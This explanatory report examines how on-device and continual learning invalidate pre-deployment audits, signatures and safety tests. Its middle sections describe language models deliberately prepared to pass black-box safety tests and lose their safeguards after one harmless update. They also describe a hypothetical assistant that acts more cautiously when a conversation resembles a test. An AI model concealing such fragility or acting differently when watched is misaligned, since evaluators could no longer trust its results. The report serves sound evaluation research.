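# On-device learning and the loss of a fixed, audited AI model after deployment

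## What a fixed model is, and how a deployed device can change it

On-device learning means changing a machine-learning model on the device that runs it, after deployment. A phone keyboard that adjusts to its owner's vocabulary can work this way, as can a sensor that recalibrates itself. Developers of most AI models, however, finish training them before release, and people who later test, certify or study a model assume it stays the same.

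The models discussed here are neural networks, which turn an input (a sound clip, a sentence, a sensor reading) into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The stored numbers a network multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights. Inference is the use of the network afterwards, which leaves the weights unchanged.

A single learning step is ordinary arithmetic. Take a toy network with one weight, $w = 0.50$, which multiplies its input by $w$. For an input of 2 it gives 1.0. Suppose the right answer was 1.6. The output was 0.6 too low, and a larger weight would have brought it closer. The usual rule, gradient descent, changes the weight by the error times the input, scaled down by a small number called the learning rate (here 0.1):

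$$\Delta w = 0.1 \times (1.6 - 1.0) \times 2 = 0.12$$

The weight becomes 0.62, and the same input now gives 1.24, which is closer to the correct output but still wrong. Training repeats this step many times, and in a real network each step adjusts millions or billions of weights at once.

A second copy of the network also starts with a weight of 0.50 and is trained on the same input, but with a right answer of 0.4, so its weight falls to 0.38. For an input of 5, the original network gives 2.5, the first copy 3.1 and the second copy 1.9. If a tester recorded the output as 2.5 before the copies shipped, that record is now wrong for both.

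### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Developers normally avoid this by stopping the learning before the testing starts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers replace a frozen model by collecting feedback, then training, testing and releasing a new version. But the model doesn't learn while people are using it, so the public gets the same model the evaluators examined.

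Test results most obviously depend on the model staying fixed. In its system card (a published test report) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that the two products share identical weights and that its evaluations come from the final snapshots unless it says otherwise. A snapshot is a complete copy of the weights at one moment. Some of the biology scores come from an earlier snapshot without the harmlessness safeguards, and Anthropic discloses this because a score means little unless the reader knows which weights produced it.

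A record of a model's origin also depends on the model staying fixed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation for signing models. The publisher computes a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, then lists the hashes and signs the list with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who published the model and whether the files are intact. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its own catalogue this way. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that hashes fail after any weight change. Changing one weight from 0.50 to 0.62 makes the check fail, and it fails in the same way whether the change came from useful learning or sabotage.

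Weight provenance is a verifiable account of where a set of weights came from and of every change since. Signing the original weights covers only part of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reduces weight provenance to two questions: what model this is, and what modifications it has undergone since release. A matching hash proves that a frozen model has not been modified, but answering the second question for a device that learns requires a record of its changes.

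Interpretability researchers try to find which parts of a network perform which functions, such as the group of connected units that makes a chatbot refuse a dangerous request. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, current methods describe a static system, and no mature methods exist for tracking these parts as the model continues to learn.

An audit here means an examination of a model by testing its behaviour, inspecting its weights or checking its records. These methods correspond roughly to the kinds of access that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. White-box access also covers the weights and the network's internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access adds documents about how the developer built the model. Audits go out of date quickly even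 when models do not learn in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that ordinary changes to a company's models and software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It calls for findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

### What persists when a system adapts

A chatbot's weights usually don't change when it recalls a user's name, although people often say it has "learned" the name. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort systems by where the adaptation is stored and how long it lasts.

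| Level | What adapts | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL0, frozen | Nothing | Not applicable | A model that treats every query separately |
| CL1, in-context | The text in front of the model | Until the session ends | A chatbot that takes earlier turns into account |
| CL2, storage-based | An external store of notes or files | Across sessions | A chatbot's memory of past conversations |
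| CL3, parameter-based | The weights, or other parameters of the system | Across sessions | A device that retrains itself on its owner's speech |

One system can combine several levels. At CL1 and CL2, behaviour may change a great deal, but the weights still match their signature, and the change is in text or data that somebody can usually read and delete. At CL3, the change is in the weights, which also produce the rest of the model's behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

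From here on, "on-device learning" means a change in the model's weights. This doesn't match CL3 exactly, because Pacchiardi and colleagues are mainly interested in general-purpose systems that adapt continuously and on their own, and they leave out one-off changes such as fine-tuning (extra training) that a user starts deliberately. A device that trains once on its owner's voice and then stops would fall outside their main concern, but this report includes it because its weights are no longer the ones anybody tested.

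Continual learning is learning from a stream of experience over time while trying to keep earlier knowledge. It needs plasticity, the capacity of a system to change its weights in response to what it meets. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) has a stricter definition, on which plasticity is the ability to adapt efficiently towards the lowest error the network could achieve. Its measure of the shortfall is

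$$\Delta_\tau(\theta) = L_\tau(f_\theta) - L^\star_{\mathcal{F},\tau}$$

that is, the error on task $\tau$ with the present weights $\theta$, minus the smallest error that any network of the same design could reach on that task. A network whose gap stays wide despite further training has lost plasticity. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) separates this from catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. A learning system has to be plastic enough to take in new things and stable enough to keep old ones, and the measures that help with one tend to cost something on the other. An auditor has a stake in this trade as well, because a test result is a claim about something staying the same.

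### Learning on each device, and releasing a new version to all

Central updates can also make an audit out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines models that organisations rent over the internet. The provider can replace such a model without changing its name, and the old audit result then no longer describes the model in use, though nothing in the result shows this. However, the provider holds the new weights and could give them to an evaluator. One test would then cover every customer the provider serves with those weights.

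When each device learns by itself, there may be as many sets of weights as devices. The textbook chapter *On-Device Learning* notes that behaviour then becomes inconsistent between devices and that there is no longer a central point for measuring performance. In federated learning, which Google's Gboard keyboard uses, devices train locally and send their weight updates, but not the raw data, to a server that merges them into a shared model. An evaluator can test the merged model, but not anything a device goes on to learn privately.

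Weight-level learning can also happen centrally. A company could let one model learn continuously from all its users, which would be CL3 with a single set of weights. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models and was probably some way off. Since then, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) has discussed a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a language model that chooses which of its 27 billion weights to modify. The researchers gave the model a deliberately broken version of itself to repair, and self-repair improved with model size. Repairing known damage is a narrower task than learning safely from the public, but it shows a large model changing its own weights.

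### Why people want devices that learn

The most obvious reason to let a model learn after deployment is that conditions change. A model trained on tidy data often does worse in the field, and a fixed coding assistant keeps making the same mistake however many times its user corrects it. People also differ so much in resting heart rate, accent and typing habits that a single model may suit few of them well.

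Privacy is another reason to train on the device, because data that never leaves it can't leak from a company's servers. *On-Device Learning* adds the case of equipment with a poor connection or none, such as pipeline monitors and agricultural sensors, which can't wait for a data centre to retrain them. Training locally also saves the cost and energy of sending data out.

Neuromorphic chips, which are processors modelled on nervous systems, can reduce the energy needed for learning on a device. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) defines them by memory that sits beside or inside the computing elements, whereas a conventional computer moves data between separate memory and processor. Many of these chips also communicate by spikes, brief signals that a unit sends only when it has something to pass on, so idle parts do little work. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language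 Models* (2026), BrainChip's Akida learns on the chip at milliwatt power, which suits wearable devices.

A model is difficult to audit when its weights change during use, which can happen on an ordinary microcontroller as well as on a neuromorphic chip. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that neuromorphic systems are difficult to audit by black-box, white-box or outside-the-box methods because their weights keep changing in response to their surroundings. This claim is too broad, because some neuromorphic chips, such as IBM's TrueNorth, have no on-chip learning, although Intel's Loihi and the research chip BrainScaleS-2 do.

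### Three situations in which devices learn

Much of the practical work concerns microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors inside appliances and sensors. In *What changes after deployment?*, Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026) survey about 70 works on learning in devices of this class and sort them by how the data changes. In their notation, $p^t(x, y)$ is the probability, at time $t$, of meeting input $x$ with right answer $y$, and $T$ is the moment of deployment. They point out that if $p^t$ never changed, learning on the device would bring no advantage, since the developer could get the same gain more reliably by collecting more data and retraining offline.

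In the single-change situation, $p^t$ shifts once, at $T$, and then stays constant. The survey's example is a voice-controlled gadget whose owner picks a personal wake word, the word that makes it start listening. Some methods need only one to five recordings, and others label the incoming audio automatically. Once the gadget has learned the word, it needs no further adaptation. In principle, someone could test it then and the result would remain valid, but they would have to test every unit sold.

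A pressure sensor's readings, by contrast, drift as its surroundings change. It learns a correction from occasional reference measurements and has to keep learning for as long as it operates, so its model never reaches a final state that someone could test. The survey calls this the concept drift regime, in which the data distribution shifts repeatedly and most of what the device learned under old conditions is worth discarding.

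The survey's third example is a brain-machine interface that turns electrical activity from the scalp into commands. The user adds new movements over time and expects the old ones to keep working. Mathematically this looks the same as the pressure sensor's situation, with $p^t$ changing after deployment. Pavan and colleagues distinguish the two because the interface must retain old concepts as it learns new ones, and forgetting one counts as failure. They use the term continual learning only for this situation.

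Few of these devices retrain the whole network, mainly because memory is scarce (one processor in the survey, built into the sensor itself, has 8 kilobytes). In the most common design, only a small final part learns and the rest stays frozen. An auditor therefore has less to re-examine, but every output still passes through the part that learns. The survey also notes that the model that will run on the device doesn't exist yet when researchers evaluate the learning method. They test the method on a recorded stream of data instead of the data it will encounter on the device.

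### Three kinds of drift

"Drift" has several meanings in this literature. One is data drift, which is change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the correct answers to them. Data drift affects the pressure sensor, and it can make a model less accurate even when its weights are frozen.

Behaviour drift is change in what the model does. On-device learning causes it, often on purpose, to keep up with data drift, but it has other causes too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the same pinned version of a hosted language model in June and in August and found that it had begun to refuse two questions on veterinary matters. The study warns that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", since a provider can alter the software around a model. Freezing the weights still removes one large source of change.

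Conductance drift is a physical change in a model's stored weights. Some chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of an analogue memory cell, which shifts with time. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model of resistive memory in which the average shift grows with the logarithm of elapsed time, so the average conductance changes as much between the first second and the first minute as between the first minute and the first hour. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) reports measurements of a different type of cell at room temperature, 10, 30 and 60 days after programming. Adjusting the voltage used to read the cells corrected most of the average shift, but left a random part that differed from device to device. Two analogue chips that start with the same frozen model can therefore hold slightly different weights two months later, even without on-device learning.

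## What theory says a test before deployment can show about a model that keeps learning

A test report describes one set of weights, $\theta_0$. After $t$ updates, the model has weights $\theta_t$. A model with weights $\theta$ gives output $f_\theta(x)$ for input $x$. The tester learns about $f_{\theta_0}$ on the inputs tried, but the owner of a learning device uses $f_{\theta_t}$, so applying the test results to the updated model requires a further assumption.

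Applying a pre-deployment test result to a frozen model assumes that its parameters are still the ones tested, $\theta_t = \theta_0$. Some properties survive learning because they don't depend on the part that learns. If a fixed filter blocks every reading above 100, no update to the network will let one through. For other properties, the tester has to assume that updates change the outputs by less than the margin by which the model passed.

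Take a thermometer that must be within 1.0 degree of the truth, and suppose its worst error in the test was 0.6. The margin is 0.4. The finding still holds for the tested inputs if learning has moved those outputs by no more than 0.4 (and if data drift hasn't changed the right answers). But $\theta_t$ doesn't exist on the day of the test, so the tester has to derive the limit from something known in advance, such as the size of the updates. The simplest way is

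$$|f_{\theta_t}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)| \le L\,\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert$$

Here $\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert$ is the distance between the two sets of weights, and $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the most the output can change per unit of distance. If each update moves the weights by at most $\delta$, then $t$ updates move them by at most $t\delta$, and a margin $m$ lasts for at least $m/(L\delta)$ updates. With a margin of 0.4, $L = 10$ and $\delta = 0.001$, that is 40 updates, so the test report could be set to expire after 40 updates.

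### Why the bound is usually too loose

In a deep network $L$ can be enormous, because each layer multiplies what the previous layer passes on. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, quote an earlier bound for a plain network of $D$ layers, each at most $W$ units wide, whose weight matrices have a size (an operator norm) of at most $R$. It multiplies the largest change in any single weight by

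$$(W\lVert x\rVert_\infty + 1)\,W D^2 R^{D-1}$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_\infty$ is the largest number in the input. For 20 layers of 100 units, with $R = 2$ and inputs no larger than 1, this comes to about 2 trillion. If no weight moves by more than a millionth, the bound guarantees only that the output will change by less than about 2 million. That is true, but it's no help to anyone certifying a thermometer.

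Measuring change relative to the size of the weights is more informative, but the effect still depends on the network's depth. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) relates the change in a network's function to a product of the relative changes in its layers. A factor of 1.01 per layer compounds to about 2.7 over 100 layers.

Distance between weights is also a poor guide to how differently two networks behave. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights entering such a unit and halving the weights leaving it does not change the network's outputs. Using a factor of a million instead of two moves the weights very far, and the outputs still stay the same. Gonon and colleagues show that any bound that uses ordinary distance can therefore be arbitrarily pessimistic.

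Their own bound avoids this problem. For each path through the network from input to output, they multiply the weights along the path, then add up how much these products differ between the two networks. Doubling and halving cancel out within each product. However, the bound holds only if no weight changes sign, and it doesn't cover attention, which is central to the models behind chatbots. A shortcut gives the exact total when every weight shrinks, as in some kinds of compression, but a learning step usually raises some weights and lowers others, in which case the shortcut gives only a minimum. Computing the bound also requires both sets of weights, so it measures an update that has already happened.

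### Two models with identical outputs

Rescaling is also a problem for black-box tests. Suppose a model computes $w_2 \cdot w_1 \cdot x$. A balanced model with weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ and a lopsided one with $(10, 0.1)$ both return every input unchanged, so no number of black-box tests could tell them apart.

Now each model takes one gradient step on the same example, with input 1 and target 2. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 w_1 x - 2)^2$. Both models output 1, so both are too low by 1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the *other* weight (times the input, which is 1), so a step of size 0.1 adds $0.1 \times w_2$ to $w_1$ and $0.1 \times w_1$ to $w_2$:

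$$\text{balanced: } (1+0.1)(1+0.1) = 1.21$$

$$\text{lopsided: } (10+0.01)(0.1+1) = 11.011$$

The balanced model moves a little way towards 2, as its designer would expect, while the lopsided model jumps to about 11.0. Multiplying out the brackets shows why. When $w_1 w_2 = 1$, the new output is

$$1 + 0.1\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + 0.01$$

and the sum of squares is 2 for the balanced model and 100.01 for the lopsided one. A black-box tester can work out the product $w_1 w_2$ but learns nothing about $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which determines what the lesson will do. If outputs above 10 were dangerous, both models would pass the test and one of them would fail after a single harmless lesson.

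### The theorems of Bakman and colleagues

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that the same thing can happen in neural networks generally. They start from a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden pairs, each an input and an output the model must not give for it, such as a request for bomb instructions and an answer that supplies them. A model is statically aligned if $f_\theta(x) \neq y$ for every pair $(x, y)$ in $\mathcal{O}$. It is robustly aligned for an update dataset $\mathcal{V}$ if it also avoids every forbidden pair after one gradient step on $\mathcal{V}$, whatever the step size.

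Their main theorem states that, under mild conditions and for any non-empty $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{V}$, static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and no black-box method can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries. The proof generalises the lopsided model by replacing the factor of ten with an invertible matrix, which cancels out of every output but changes the gradient. With a suitable matrix, one step on $\mathcal{V}$ produces a chosen forbidden output. The conditions rule out special cases, such as update data the model already fits perfectly, from which it would learn nothing.

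A further theorem shows that static alignment puts no ceiling on the number of forbidden pairs a model can produce after one step, and that this number can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters. The hidden layer needs roughly a few more units than the number of forbidden outputs. Bakman and colleagues also tested this on a language model by adding small trainable modules of different sizes. With larger modules, the model could withhold more random sequences before an update and produce them afterward, and the number of sequences rose roughly in line with module size.

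The definition of robustness is very strict because it covers steps of any size. Even the balanced model above would reach 11 with a step of about 2.3. But the proof fixes the step size in advance, so the result doesn't rely on absurdly large steps. In the proof, only the network's last two layers change. Many microcontroller systems also train only a small final part of the network, and that design alone doesn't exempt them from the theorem.

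### One harmless update to a language model

The theorems show that fragile models exist. Bakman and colleagues then built examples from two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have about 3 billion and 7 billion weights. They compared each ordinary model with a version specially prepared to be fragile. One test used AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful instructions, and measured the share of answers that a separate safety model classified as safe. The main update was a single gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. For comparison, they tried a step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

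| Model | Before any update | After one Alpaca update | After one mathematics update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.923 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 0.852 | 0.809 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 0.948 | 0.044 | 0.853 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral scored better than the ordinary one, so a buyer choosing on this test would have picked the wrong model. One training step later, the fragile model gave safe answers to fewer than one in twenty of the harmful instructions. Fragile models also began to give wrong answers to trivia questions and to reveal information they were supposed to have forgotten. Further training on harmless data did not repair the damage quickly. After 200 steps on Alpaca data, the fragile Llama had recovered only to 0.185.

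The mathematics update did much less, and its effect on the fragile Mistral (a fall of 0.095) was close to its effect on the ordinary one (0.066). The kind of data a device learns from therefore matters, but this result doesn't show that mathematics updates are generally safe. When Bakman and colleagues prepared a fragile Llama for a step ten times larger, one mathematics update made it comply with most AdvBench requests. The method didn't work with steps ten times smaller than in the main test, as the models either failed the test before any update or didn't change after it.

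Bakman and colleagues say they planted this fragility, and they leave open whether it ever arises in normal training. Experiments are needed to find out how well the safety training of ordinary models survives later updates. Because the fragility was planted, the table is little help in estimating the chance that a given device will fail this way. It does show that a good black-box score can't rule the failure out, which matters most when a tester has reason to distrust the supplier.

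The demonstration also falls short of the proof, in which the sound and fragile models have exactly the same outputs. The prepared language models only behaved alike on the tests, so a thorough enough tester might have noticed a difference. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever prepares a model can make it behave as desired on any fixed benchmark, since large networks have ample capacity to memorise.

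The theorem covers only black-box tests. Anyone who could read the toy models' weights would immediately notice the 10 and the 0.1. A tester with a copy of a real model could also update the copy and test the result, as Bakman and colleagues call for. But the tester has to choose which updates to try. One who tried only the mathematics update with the ordinary step size would have seen the fragile Llama score 0.923 and might well have approved it.

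### How small approved losses add up

If the original test results can't be relied on for later versions, a regulator could require a new test before each update. Medical researchers do something similar in non-inferiority trials, where they check that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a small margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how effectiveness can decline from one generation to the next when a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial.

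Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 90% of cases, and the rule lets each update be up to 2 points worse than the version before it. The first update may score 88 and the second 86. The tenth may score 70, and every approval along the way followed the rule. If each update instead has to come within 2 points of the *original*, the tenth must score at least 88, just like the first. With $a_t$ for accuracy after $t$ updates and $\epsilon$ for the permitted loss, the two rules guarantee

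$$a_t \ge a_0 - t\epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_t \ge a_0 - \epsilon$$

*A victim of its own progress*, which discusses trials of migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparison drug's original trials against placebo.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated such rules for diagnostic software. An update had to improve at least one of two measures, sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software flags) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), without lowering the other by more than 5 points. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Each update could count as an improvement on one measure while the software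 got steadily worse on both. In another simulation, the proposals improved at first, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement.

| Each update compared with | Final sensitivity, steadily worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, proposals that improve and decline |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| The latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
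| All approved versions so far | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each update with the original stopped the creep, but software that had improved could still lose most of its gains and satisfy the rule. Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far and correcting statistically for the number of tests. This did well in both simulations but approved good updates more slowly.

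These protections assume that conditions stay roughly the same, but on-device learning is mostly meant for conditions that change. When Feng and colleagues simulated a setting in which the ranking of the models kept changing, the strictest policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for leaving the original model unchanged. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), lets the software decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If conditions change by no more than a known amount at a time, the average loss can't exceed that penalty plus a chosen margin. But the method needs fresh cases with correct answers at every stage, which a hospital may be able to supply but a sensor in a field usually can't.

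The choice of comparison also matters when researchers measure forgetting. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, updated driving planners (networks that choose a car's path) on seven groups of traffic scenarios in turn. The updates took place offline, not on vehicles. The usual measure, backward transfer, compares the final score on each group with the score just after the planner trained on that group. Li and colleagues also compared the final scores with those of the planner originally deployed. The two are related by

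$$\Delta_{\text{fin}} = \Delta_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{6}{7}\,\text{BWT}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{fin}}$ is the total change since deployment, BWT is backward transfer, and $\Delta_{\text{end}}$ is the average change already present when the planner has just trained on each group. Over 12 runs of one planner, backward transfer showed no detectable change, so by that measure the planner had forgotten nothing. Yet in simulated driving all 12 final versions did worse than the original. The damage was in $\Delta_{\text{end}}$, which the usual measure leaves out. In one run the original passed 32 of 56 test scenarios. After seven updates to all its weights, the planner failed 19 of those 32 and passed only 4 that it had failed before.

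A device that learns from every reading has no natural moment to stop for approval. Its designer could limit the total change since the original test, but would still need a way to measure that change on each unit.

### When a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an evaluation of a continually learning model has a "half-life" because, after enough learning, the model is no longer the system that was evaluated. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that learns from what satisfies its users. Some users object when the assistant refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons, so it gradually refuses less, although nobody has attacked it. It might also learn about software vulnerabilities from the security researchers it helps, or begin to behave more cautiously whenever a conversation resembles a test.

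These are thought experiments, and "half-life" suggests a steadier decline than the theory supports. The lopsided model's test result was worthless after one update, while the same result for another model might hold for years. Still, the argument leads to the sensible proposal that a test report should state how long its findings are meant to last and what would trigger a new test. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concedes that there is no mature theory for setting those limits.

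In language-model agents that work over long periods, learning might change goals as well as skills. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likens deployment to an extra phase of training in which the objective is to do well at the agent's job. Nobody selects the material for this phase with safety in mind, whereas the developer chose the earlier training material with care. The post compares this to how people paid by the billable hour can become less honest about how they spend their time. An agent's goals might also change through reflection. If it finds that two of them conflict, it may rank one above the other, and an agent that can learn keeps that conclusion after the conversation ends. The post presents both mechanisms as plausible, and considers them much more dangerous when an agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version its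 developer tested.

Testing an agent that keeps learning is hard before release, even in principle, because its later behaviour may depend on months of connected events. A tester can fill an artificial memory with the same amount of material, but can't easily reproduce how one event led to another.

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan notes that current safety evaluations cost too much to run continually during use, and that a model that repeatedly meets the same test may adapt to it. A tester can avoid the second problem by testing a copy of the model with learning switched off. Chan also suggests checks that don't need a known right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the laws have changed. Nobody had applied such checks to continual learning when Chan wrote, and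 Chan doubts that they would be enough on their own.

### Testing the path instead of the snapshot

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system by its internal state $z_{s,t}$ after turn $t$ of session $s$, which includes the weights and any stored memories. The system draws its answer to an input $x$ from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$, so the same question can get different answers at different times. Since the full state is too large to examine directly, they summarise it as a behavioural profile of what the system can do and what it tends to do. A conventional test measures this profile once, but they want evaluators to study how it changes as the system learns.

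The proposal includes a sandbox in which evaluators let copies of the system learn over many sessions. The evaluators can write the inputs, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. They pause the learning at intervals to test the system, then resume it. Many such runs would give an estimate of how often ordinary use leads to a bad outcome and how hard an attacker would have to work to cause one.

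The other part is forecasting. Each sandbox run records a state, the experiences that followed and the resulting profile. Evaluators could train a monitor on these records to predict where a deployed system is heading, with a stated degree of confidence, so that someone can step in early. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the example of a statistical model that predicts a chatbot's behaviour as evidence builds up within a conversation. The chatbot's weights stay fixed in that example, and prediction would be harder if they were changing.

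They concede two obstacles that might defeat the approach. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two copies grows by 10% with each update, a difference of one millionth reaches 1 after about 145 updates. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 72 updates. Weather forecasters face this problem even though they know the equations well.

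The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Every run in the sandbox might settle into a harmless one, while a rare sequence of experiences leads to a harmful one. If 300 independent runs produce no failure, a standard calculation puts the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Across a million devices, that still allows up to 10,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the sandbox resembles real use, and an attacker would make sure that it did not. One pair of diverging runs can demonstrate chaos, and one bad run can reveal another attractor, but no number of good runs can prove that neither exists.

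Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that nobody yet knows how common these obstacles are, and that developers can design systems to avoid them. They suggest, for example, a contractive update rule, which shrinks the differences between copies. If each update shrinks the difference by 10%, two copies that learn from the same data end up the same. If their owners' data push them apart by at most $d$ at each update, they never end up more than $10d$ apart, because at that distance the shrinkage cancels the push. This would make a fleet of devices much easier to sample, although all of them could still converge on the same bad behaviour. They also suggest capping how much a system can learn before someone checks it, and pausing or reversing learning when forecasts become unreliable. They acknowledge that all of these measures are voluntary.

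General-purpose systems do too many things for anyone to test them fully after every update. For a device that only recognises one wake word or corrects one sensor, the designer may be able to store a small set of test cases on the device and run them after each update, as long as the right answers don't change.

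## Experiments on accuracy as models learn over long periods

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network can lose an old skill while it learns a new one, even when it has room for both, because each weight contributes to many different answers. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is first trained to give 1 for the input (1, 1). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally until they reach (0.5, 0.5). The network is then trained to give 0 for the input (1, 0). The second number in this input is zero, so $w_2$ doesn't change and $w_1$ falls to 0. The new answer is now right, but the old input gives 0.5 instead of 1. Weights of (0, 1) would have got both right, and training on both examples together would have found them. A developer can mix old examples in with new ones, but a device with a few kilobytes of memory can't store many.

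Researchers commonly measure forgetting as the peak accuracy on a class minus the final accuracy, averaged over the classes:

$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\max_{t}\, a_{k,t} - a_{k,n}\right)$$

Here $a_{k,t}$ is the accuracy on class $k$ after lesson $t$, $n$ is the last lesson and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose a brain-machine interface learns three movements, one per lesson, with these invented accuracies (in per cent):

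| Movement | After lesson 1 | After lesson 2 | After lesson 3 | Peak minus final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left hand | 90 | 70 | 55 | 35 |
| Right hand | – | 85 | 75 | 10 |
| Feet | – | – | 88 | 0 |

The average is 15 points, or 22.5 without the last movement, which always scores zero because nothing came after it. An interface that never learned a movement properly would also score close to zero on it, because it would have had little accuracy to lose.

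*Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) reports training language models on web text, Wikipedia articles and school mathematics in different orders. How much the standard designs forgot varied substantially with the order, so a single forgetting score is a poor guide to how much a model will forget when a device's owner chooses what it learns.

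### How a model trains on its own guesses

The forgetting measure requires correct answers, which many devices never receive. Test-time adaptation adjusts the weights using only the inputs. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes Tent, a 2021 method that much of the later work builds on.

For each batch of images, the network assigns every image a probability for each class. Tent computes the entropy of these probabilities, $H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which is high when the probability is spread across many classes and zero when it is all on one. It then takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy, and the updated network processes the next batch. The step changes only some scaling and shifting parameters between the layers, but every output depends on them.

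Making the network more confident tends to help if most of its guesses are right. But suppose it sees a blurred dog and gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, for an entropy of 0.67. Training might move these to 0.9 and 0.1, which cuts the entropy to 0.33. The method is meant to lower entropy, but here the network has become more confident in a wrong answer and more likely to label the next blurred dog "cat". A network that answers "cat" with certainty to every picture has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

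In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tracked a model's predictions for ten classes on a stream of images where all classes were equally common. The model adapted using ETA, a variant of Tent that skips images the model is unsure about or that resemble earlier ones. It predicted a wide range of classes at first, but later stopped predicting any of the ten.

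### Adapting models on long streams

Researchers call this failure collapse. Press and colleagues test for it more simply, by checking whether the adapting model has become less accurate than the same model left unchanged. They built streams of 7.5 million distorted photographs, ten times as long as the usual benchmark, in which one distortion gradually gives way to another, as fog might turn to rain. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes.

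| Method | Usual benchmark | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium | Long stream, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA was more than twice as accurate as the frozen model on the usual benchmark, but it was nearly useless on the medium long stream. A tester who had only the usual benchmark, which is a shorter stream, would have approved it. The second row shows a much milder kind of adaptation, which recalculates the average and spread of the signals inside the network for each batch and trains nothing. It beat the frozen model in every test.

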